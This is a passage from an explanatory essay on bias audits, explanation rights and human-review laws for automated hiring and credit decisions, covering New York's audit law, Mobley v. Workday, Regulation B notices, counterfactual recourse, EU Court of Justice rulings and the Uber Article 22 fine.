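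The DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies by their published audits, so neither check could reveal an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

The DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and receives few will see little evidence of non-compliance. The DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

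### Bias testing by British employers

Britain has no equivalent of Local Law 144, but its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), holds employers responsible for the tools they use, even ones they didn't build. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in 2026, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

Many of these employers told the ICO that they had asked developers about bias testing, run trials of their own or monitored results, in some cases with monthly reviews. But according to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers had not fully assessed whether their outcomes were biased, and only a few regularly reviewed them. Checking outcomes takes more work than asking a vendor for its test results, because the employer has to collect and keep analysing data on its applicants.

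One employer used a chat-based test that rated candidates green, amber or red, though a red rating did not automatically rule anyone out. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, there was no sign that the employer periodically checked the ratings for bias or counted how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates rated red. Without that count, the employer couldn't show that its reviewers ever went against the tool's ratings, which also affects whether the ICO considers human involvement meaningful.

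The employers volunteered, so they may well be more careful than most. The ICO also did not study what happened to candidates, so its report can't show how biased the tools were. Its earlier audit of developers found that many tested their tools against the four-fifths rule. In *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, the London barristers' chambers Cloisters treats the use of this American convention as a sign that some developers don't understand British discrimination law.

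### Testing from outside

A researcher can test an employer for bias without its cooperation by sending it pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* summarises studies that used this method on human recruiters, who called back more applicants with white-sounding names than with African-American-sounding ones.

Pairing removes differences in qualifications and makes small samples more informative. Suppose a researcher sends an employer 400 pairs, and the employer invites 64 of the men and 48 of the women, the same rates as in the first example (16% and 12%). In 34 pairs the employer invites both applicants, in 30 only the man and in 14 only the woman. Only the 44 pairs with different outcomes reveal unequal treatment, and an employer that ignored sex would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 only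 about 2% of the time. The result from these 800 invented applicants therefore meets the usual level of statistical significance, while the result from the audit of 900 real applicants did not.

Tests with paired CVs can miss a serious form of bias. If a tool marks down gaps in employment, it will treat two identical CVs the same, even if far more women than men have such gaps in real life. An audit of real applicants would detect this effect. An outside auditor also sees only the employer's reply, so she can't tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected the application. The test is also hard to run where applicants must record a video or sit a timed assessment.

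An auditor with access to the software avoids some of these difficulties because she can change one detail of an application and run it again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing individual decisions this way. It recommends that a person review any decision the audit flags, since an automatic correction based on a false alarm could harm a candidate. Local Law 144 does not give auditors a right to access the software.

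### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. The most important American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in San Francisco in 2023. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiffs applied for jobs with its customers and allege that its tools screened out Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. They rely mainly on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even unintentionally.

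Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs argue Workday is liable as an agent of the employers they applied to, and that Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue in July 2024. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes her decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes. Without liability for agents, an employer could blame the software for a rejection, and the vendor could reply that it was not the employer.

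In June 2026 the judge in the Workday lawsuit went further under California law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from a law firm that defends employers, reports her view that an agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct, even if its customer would not be liable under the same law. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that she also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses employment gaps and other "proxy indicators" to screen out people with disabilities or illnesses. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Employers are still responsible for their own hiring decisions.

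These rulings decide which claims may proceed, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and says that its software considers only job qualifications and that the company tests its products rigorously.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a collective action for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and reject the plaintiffs' request for wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that she will hold a hearing on the wider classes in March 2027.

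In a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the firm's lawyers explain the plaintiffs' argument that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic is discriminatory. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. An audit of pooled data can reveal little about any one customer if Workday is right that results vary widely between them. New York puts legal duties only on employers, which leaves out the company best placed to fix the tool if the plaintiffs are right.

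Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Lawsuits are a slow substitute for federal enforcement. Mobley's has lasted more than three years without a ruling on whether the tools discriminate, and few applicants know that software screened them.

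### Certificates for weak tools

A tool that scored applicants at random would usually do well in a large bias audit, because it would select every group at about the same rate. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool identifies people who would do the job well. Critics therefore worry about "audit washing", in which a firm uses a narrow test to vouch for a poor product. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor issued "pass" verdicts even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no "fail" verdicts in its published audits.

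Some auditors examine more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for New York audits that also cover how a company governs its tool and assesses the risks. However, an employer that only wants to comply with the law can hire a cheaper auditor.

The best argument for even a weak audit is that other people can use it. Gerchick and colleagues turned the published reports into an open dataset, and the Comptroller used a list drawn partly from such research to show that the DCWP had missed likely violations. Employers' reluctance to publish also suggests that they expect someone to read the results. But the argument only holds for audits that are published and remain available, and some employers replaced the first year's report with the second at the same web address.

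Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. Auditors would report disparities at the thresholds employers use, along with the range of results possible given the missing data. Registration would help only if the law's scope were also clearer, because an employer could otherwise avoid the law by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than any other factor.

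## Giving reasons that a person can contest

Borrowers are better placed than job applicants to learn why a model rejected them. American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and European judges and regulators have recently spelled out what a person can ask about an automated credit decision. Depending on what she is contesting, a refused applicant may need to know that a model scored her, what data it had, which factors counted against her and what would have changed the result.

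### Errors in the data, the inference and the rule

Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 0.02 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.03 × card use,

where card use is a person's credit-card balance as a percentage of their limit. The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant earns $40,000 and owes $5,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so her card use is 50%. She scores 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and the lender refuses her.

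The data may be wrong. If she repaid $2,500 before applying and her credit report didn't include the payment, her true card use is 25%, her score should be 0.05 and the lender should have approved her. To find the mistake, she has to see the balance the lender used and learn where it came from. She doesn't need to know the formula, and a bank statement should be enough to prove the mistake.

The data may also be right while the inference from them is wrong. Perhaps her card company cut its customers' limits last month, and hers fell from $20,000 to $10,000. The share of her limit that she was using doubled although she borrowed nothing more, and the model now treats her like someone who has run up debt. The cut is a fact the model lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, though a less decisive one. She will think of mentioning it only if she knows that using so much of her limit counted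 heavily against her.

A person may also object to the rule itself. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application a lender's system rejected automatically. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He objected that neither sex nor language should have counted, though the lender had recorded both correctly and he had no overlooked fact to offer. He could make this objection because the explanation named both factors. If the model had instead used a factor correlated with sex or language, he would have needed a bias audit to show the connection.

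### The American refusal notice

Two federal laws govern what an American lender must tell someone it turns down. One of them, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to send an "adverse action notice" whether a person or a model made the decision. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender has 30 days to send the notice, which must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender can owe someone a notice even if she hasn't filled in a form. For example, telling a caller that she wouldn't get a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy counts as refusing an application.

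Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that denies credit to give the "principal reasons". The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at an address too briefly.

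The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when the lender relied on a credit report. According to the website RegAlert, the lender's notice must include the name and address of the agency that supplied the report, the date and source of any credit score, and the applicant's right to a free copy of her file. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. So our applicant has to dispute a missing payment with the agency, which must investigate, and explain the card limit to the lender.

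The first law therefore helps mainly with errors of inference, and the second with errors in the data. Neither helps much with problems in the rule, because the lender can keep its weights and threshold secret. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider the application after the applicant objects.

### How lenders choose the principal reasons

In a simple scoring formula, a lender can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant and calculating how many points she loses on each factor. The result depends on the reference. Regulation B's interpretation accepts a comparison with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and also a comparison with all applicants. Suppose the two groups have these averages:

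| Reference group | Average income | Average card use | Points she loses on income | Points she loses on card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | $60,000 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All applicants | $50,000 | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The applicant's main problem is income in one comparison and card use in the other, although the model and her data are the same. A notice would have room for both reasons here. But if a model uses thirty factors and the notice lists four, the choice of comparison can decide whether she hears about her card use. Comparing her with people who barely passed is probably better if she wants to know what kept her from approval, but lenders may use either comparison.

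The calculation gets harder when factors interact. Suppose a model deducts 0.7 points only if a person has both a low income and high card use. If we start from a reference applicant with neither and change one factor at a time, the score drops only at the second change, so we would attribute the whole deduction to whichever factor we changed second. SHAP, a widely used method of explaining models, averages over all the possible orders and assigns 0.35 points to each factor. This divides the deduction fairly, but it is misleading as advice, since an applicant with both could regain the full 0.7 points by changing either one.

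### Federal guidance on complex models

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars about notices of this kind. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular meant that lenders who use artificial intelligence in credit decisions still have to meet the notice requirements. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms, whose ready-made reasons may not match what a complex model used.

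Neither is in force. The CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that the agency withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with circulars on investigating disputed credit reports and on algorithmic scores in hiring. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the withdrawal notice, which calls the decision "not necessarily final". The NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

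National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, on complex algorithms, in May 2026. The article's description of the circular closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the magazine may have confused the two, and a lender should check with the CFPB before relying on it. Either way, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them and both remain in force.

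Legal changes have done more to weaken objections to the rule itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the changes that took effect on July 21, 2026. One removes the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, so a borrower who discovers that a factor excludes far more women than men can no longer cite Regulation B to argue that the effect alone is unlawful. None of the listed changes concerns the notice.

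### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in an applicant's data that would have produced a different result. This tells her how far she was from approval, which a principal reason doesn't. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without anyone having to publish the model.

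Our applicant is 0.7 points short. Each additional thousand dollars of income adds 0.02 points, so she would have needed $35,000 more, or $75,000 in all. Each percentage point of reduction in card use adds 0.03 points, so she would have needed card use about 23.3 percentage points lower, just under 27%. A reduction of only 23 percentage points would have left her score at −0.01. She could also have combined the two, for example with $5,000 more income and card use of 30%.

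Many combinations would work, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the applicant's real data. They measure distance by adding up

|change in a factor| ÷ the factor's typical spread,

where the typical spread is the median distance of people from the median person. Without this step, the answer would depend on whether the lender recorded income in dollars or thousands. If the spread is $15,000 for income and 20 points for card use, the income change has a distance of 2.3 and the card-use change 1.2. The software would therefore tell her about her cards.

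The distance measures how unusual a change would be across the population, not how hard it would be for the applicant. Someone about to start a much better job might find the income change easier. A lender can partly avoid this problem by offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest.

### Recourse

Recourse is a change an affected person could make that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), showed how to check whether a person has recourse. The lender first records which factors people can change, in which direction and how far. Nobody can lower their age, for instance. For models that add up weighted factors, as in our example, the method finds the easiest permitted change that would lead to acceptance, or proves that there isn't one. A lender can run the check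 before it uses a model to find what share of refused applicants would have no way to qualify.

Everybody has recourse in principle under our two-factor formula, since anyone who pays off their cards scores at least zero. Suppose the lender adds a 0.9-point penalty for a recent bankruptcy. If our applicant had one, she would score −0.1 even with no card debt. She would have to raise her income to $45,000 as well as pay off her cards, and if she couldn't, she would have no recourse until the bankruptcy dropped out of the data.

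A permitted change can still be impractical. Even without a bankruptcy, she would have to repay about $2,330 to lower her card use enough, which would take nearly two years if she can spare $100 a month. The $35,000 rise would nearly double her income. And if the model also counted time in a job, she could lose points by moving to a better-paid one, although the explanation held everything else constant.

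The advice may also become outdated if the lender retrains the model before she finishes following it. Suppose she takes two years, and in that time the lender retrains the model after a bad year, raising the weight on card use from 0.03 to 0.04. She returns with card use of 26%, which would have given her a score of 0.02 under the old formula. Under the new one she scores −0.24 and the lender refuses her again, even though the advice was correct when she received it.

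A lender could reduce this risk by recommending a margin. If it had told her to aim for 20%, she would have passed under both formulas, though she would have had to repay about $670 more. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would mean making some loans that its new model rates as too risky. At the least, it can date the advice and warn her that the formula may change, because a counterfactual that accurately describes the old decision may be of little use in predicting the next one.

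The requirements of recourse and of contesting a rule can conflict. "You would have been approved if you were a woman" is useless as advice, and software that looks only for changes a person can make would leave it out. But the Finnish applicant needed exactly that information to contest the rule. A lender that wants its explanations to serve both purposes has to report the unchangeable factors that affected the decision as well as the steps an applicant can take.

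### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on what a scoring company must explain. A mobile-phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result, the company said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

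An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation or a proper reason for withholding one. The dispute then turned to what the company had to disclose. A court-appointed expert wanted CK to have her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth.

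The Court of Justice held that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right applies to decisions covered by Article 22, which deals with solely automated decisions. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step. A company also can't excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

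CK could use a separate right of access to check her data and obtain the score that the company had actually sent to the operator. The company also had to explain why that score differed from the one it gave her. The judgment gives people some help with both data and inference, but less with checking the explanation. The expert's list would have let CK test the company's account, whereas people have to take a short explanation in plain language largely on trust unless a regulator or court checks it.

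### The Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to turn such principles into instructions in draft guidelines it published on April 21, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that organisations would have to give two kinds of explanation. Everyone would get a general one, usually before the decision, covering the kinds of data the system uses and how much each factor tends to count. People who asked would also get a specific one, normally within a month, covering their own data, the weights in their case, and intermediate results such as scores or categories.

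The AP wants explanations to be plain and definite. PPC Land reports its example of a bad explanation, that a loan applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", and a better one, that the size of the loan she asked for mattered most. The draft also cites an Amsterdam court's view that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear.

The draft sorts models by how easy they are to explain, with small decision trees and simple formulas among the easiest. The AP's example predicts a house price as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. A formula this short is itself a good explanation, and so is the formula for our two-factor score. The Court of Justice objected only to offering complex formulas as explanations.

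Explaining the decisions of larger models requires methods such as SHAP or counterfactuals. The AP cites a study which found that none of these methods yet explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add information of their own. The AP thinks no adequate method exists for the most opaque models. An organisation would have to establish whether it could explain a model's results before using the model. Asking a large language model to explain itself would not be enough. A model asked for the square root of 9 may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not describe how the model produced it.

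An article on Mondaq about American state laws that take effect in 2027 calls this one of the strictest positions so far. It argues that a company with an opaque model can still describe the data, its policies, how it validated the model and what human review it offers. That would help an auditor, but it wouldn't tell our applicant that her card use was the problem, so she wouldn't think to mention the cut in her limit. If the decision matters to people and a simpler model predicts nearly as well, the AP's approach gives the lender a good reason to use the simpler one.

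The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has raised a similar concern about hiring. Some employers see more detailed results from an online assessment than the candidate does, which makes it hard or impossible for the candidate to respond to those results. The explanation guidance is still a proposal, but the AP promised a final version later in 2026 in its notice for a workshop at the CPDP conference in May.

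### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders worry that people who know the rules will game them. Our applicant could borrow $2,400 from her brother, pay down her card and apply the next day. Her card use would be 26% and the lender would approve her, although she would owe as much as before.

But some people who follow the advice do become safer borrowers. If she repaid the $2,400 from her wages, the lender would have gained a better customer by explaining its decision. The lender can also make the trick harder, for example by averaging card use over six months or by asking about all of an applicant's debts. Borrowers have long known roughly what raises a FICO score, and lenders still find the score useful. The objection is more convincing in fraud detection, where a criminal may need only one successful payment and has a strong incentive to study the rules.

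The worry about trade secrets also has some merit. One letter telling our applicant that she needed either $35,000 more income or 23.3 points less card use would give a competitor two points on the line between approval and refusal. Because the formula is linear, the competitor could use those two points to work out that the lender approves anyone whose income in thousands is at least 1.5 times their card use. Each letter would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of interacting factors, but a competitor could collect many letters.

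The Dutch draft would let an organisation limit an explanation for either reason only if it could point to a specific risk. The organisation would still have to explain as much as it could, say that it had withheld something and why, and tell the person how to complain. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

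This procedure protects the formula from competitors without letting the company judge its own claim, but it is slow. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the company had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

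## Legal rights to human review

To get her phone contract, CK needed both an explanation and someone at the operator who could review her case and change the decision. A growing number of laws give people a right to that kind of review, and most work in roughly the same way. They apply only when a decision is automated to a certain degree. The deployer must then tell the person about the automated system and have a human consider her case, either before the decision takes effect or afterwards if she asks. A regulator or court can penalise a deployer that does neither. The threshold is the weak point, because a deployer that stays below it does not have to do either.

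### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right covers automatic refusals of online loan applications and automatic rejections of job applicants. It does not normally cover a campaign's use of voter scores to choose which leaflet to send, because the effect on the voter is too small.

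Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 of the GDPR works as a general ban on significant decisions made solely by automated means, although it is worded as an individual right. A deployer may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows them. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the decision. A lender therefore needs a human to take part before it refuses anyone, unless an exception applies, in which case it can refuse automatically and review only the cases of people who object.

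Either way, the review has to be meaningful. Under the European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch regulator, repeats the European regulators' warning that a deployer cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement".

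### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied lenders with estimates of how likely people were to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. On that view, SCHUFA would have had no duties to her under Article 22, and the lender, which did have them, would not have known how the score worked.

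The Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused people with low scores.

Article 22 therefore still covers a score when a loan officer signs off on each decision and always follows the score. But the Court didn't define "strongly" numerically. A lender that refuses 98% of the applicants who score below its threshold clearly draws strongly on the score, whereas it is uncertain whether one that refuses 60% does. An applicant can't tell from her own refusal which kind of lender she is dealing with. Only the lender holds the record of how often it departs from the score, and that record has become legal evidence.

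Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting the site.

### Uber's driver deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection regulator, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts, the largest penalty under Article 22. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The AP took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces two earlier fines to the same complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing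 to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. A driver whose account was closed could not earn through Uber. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions, in breach of Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, and that Uber has since stopped both violations.

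Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to object. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also says few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

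That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't measure how many people the case concerns. The AP hasn't published a number either, so it's hard for outsiders to judge whether the fine is proportionate. The AP based the amount on turnover. PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. A court might accept that some suspensions were too brief to count as significant, but their length has no bearing on the finding that software made the decision.

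Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The courts may well reduce or annul the fine. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was still being challenged.

If the AP has its facts right, this was an easy case because nobody looked at the files. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered a harder case, brought separately by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the accusations, but the court found their role little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown what they knew or what qualified them to judge. A deployer that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that the review was real.

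### The newer laws

Legislators have since written laws that rely less on the word "solely" to define when they apply. The National Law Review, an American legal publication, compares the state laws, and Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) describes the Italian one.

| Law | Trigger | What the person gets | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Information Commissioner | 5 February 2026 |
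| Connecticut: Public Act 26-15 | Technology is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision | An explanation that technology influenced the decision | – | 1 October 2026 |
| Italy: Legislative Decree 179 | An employer uses AI in decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline or performance | A human decision-maker, and reasons on request | Decisions that breach the rule are void | 23 October 2026 |
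| EU: Platform Work Directive | A platform uses automated systems to manage its workers | A human decision before suspension or termination, and a written reply to a review request within two weeks | National authorities and courts | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Technology "materially influences" a consequential decision | Notice, correction of data, human review and reconsideration | Attorney general, who has issued draft rules | 1 January 2027 |
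| California: SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act | An employer relies "primarily" on a system to discipline or dismiss | Human corroboration, notice, and a description of the data on request | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |

Until February 2026 the UK had the same ban on automating significant decisions as the EU. Now a deployer may automate most of them if it provides the safeguards in the table, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy quotes the British regulator, the ICO, describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can now refuse an applicant automatically and leave it to her to object. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as well. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company decide by automated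 means alone even where a human could have made the decision.

The British safeguards still depend on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act requires anyone who judges this to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) gives the regulator's draft interpretation. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the ICO considers token reviews insufficient and treats a decision as automated if the person involved could not genuinely influence it. The directory publisher Chambers adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

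Italy's decree covers the final decision to hire but excludes recruitment and selection, even where these end a candidate's chances. An employer could let software reject 900 of 1,000 applicants and still comply with the decree, as long as a person chose among the rest. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those 900, but the decree adds the least protection during this early screening, which is the stage employers automate most.

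California's No Robo Bosses Act doesn't cover hiring, and it exempts gig workers, so it would not help drivers like the 171 who complained about Uber. The Platform Work Directive does cover gig workers. Separate California privacy rules, which apply from January 2027, cover hiring and lending. They give people notice and a right to opt out, though employers can limit that right. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

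### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems, whereas the other laws in this section mostly give rights to the person a decision affects. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, evaluating workers and scoring people for credit. The company that develops such a system must design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

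A deployer can't avoid these duties by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. A lawyer's article in the National Law Review points out that a system can be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision. But Article 14 gives a refused applicant no right to demand a review. It also requires that overseers be able to catch errors, which is easier to show than that they actually catch them. Levitina argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act neglect the quality of the human reviewers. She wants deployers to assess reviewers' qualifications and performance along with the software, since reviewers and software produce the decision together.

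The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human review in both fields.

### Token reviewers

A law that applies only to "solely" automated decisions gives deployers a reason to add a human reviewer who does very little. The lender in the running example flags 1,300 applications a month. A clerk who spent 30 seconds approving each refusal would need about 11 hours a month, compared with 217 hours for ten-minute reviews. The guidelines forbid the 30-second approval, but the applicant cannot tell which review took place because the letter is the same in both cases.

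Deployers also decide for themselves whether Article 22 covers their decisions. Levitina points out that a company which believes human involvement exempts its decisions may conclude that it needn't tell people about the automation. People who aren't told have no reason to suspect a breach, so they don't complain to the regulator.

According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. These figures may depend heavily on labelling, as the ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. In a separate survey of businesses that use AI, 84% said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly. The ICO infers that full automation is uncommon because people remain involved. However, Kingsley Napley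 reports that many employers in the ICO's work on recruitment believed they had a human in the loop when the involvement was not meaningful. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) adds that the ICO ordered some employers to change their practices and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

Colorado and Connecticut reduce the incentive to appoint a token reviewer, because their duties apply whenever a score materially influences a refusal, however many people sign it. The drawback is that a lender whose officers review every file carefully must send the same notices as one whose officers don't. California's "primarily" standard is easier to avoid, because an employer can say that it gave a manager's opinion as much weight as the score. Employers can avoid New York's audit law in the same way.

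Another problem with California's Act is that it lets the reviewer corroborate a dismissal with the same data that the system used. The AP's consultation paper gives the example of an algorithm that marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late after going to the dentist. A reviewer who looked only at the clock records could honestly corroborate that output without learning of the appointment. The Act does bar employers from using a system whose output a reviewer can't independently verify, as another article in the National Law Review explains. That would stop employers from dismissing people on an unexplained score, but it wouldn't require anyone to ask the employee why he was late.

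### What would prove a real review

Formal authority to override an algorithm is weak evidence of effective human review. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines among the reasons why advisers often could not do so effectively. The consultation paper from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds monitoring as a reason. The advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and in a pilot the trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

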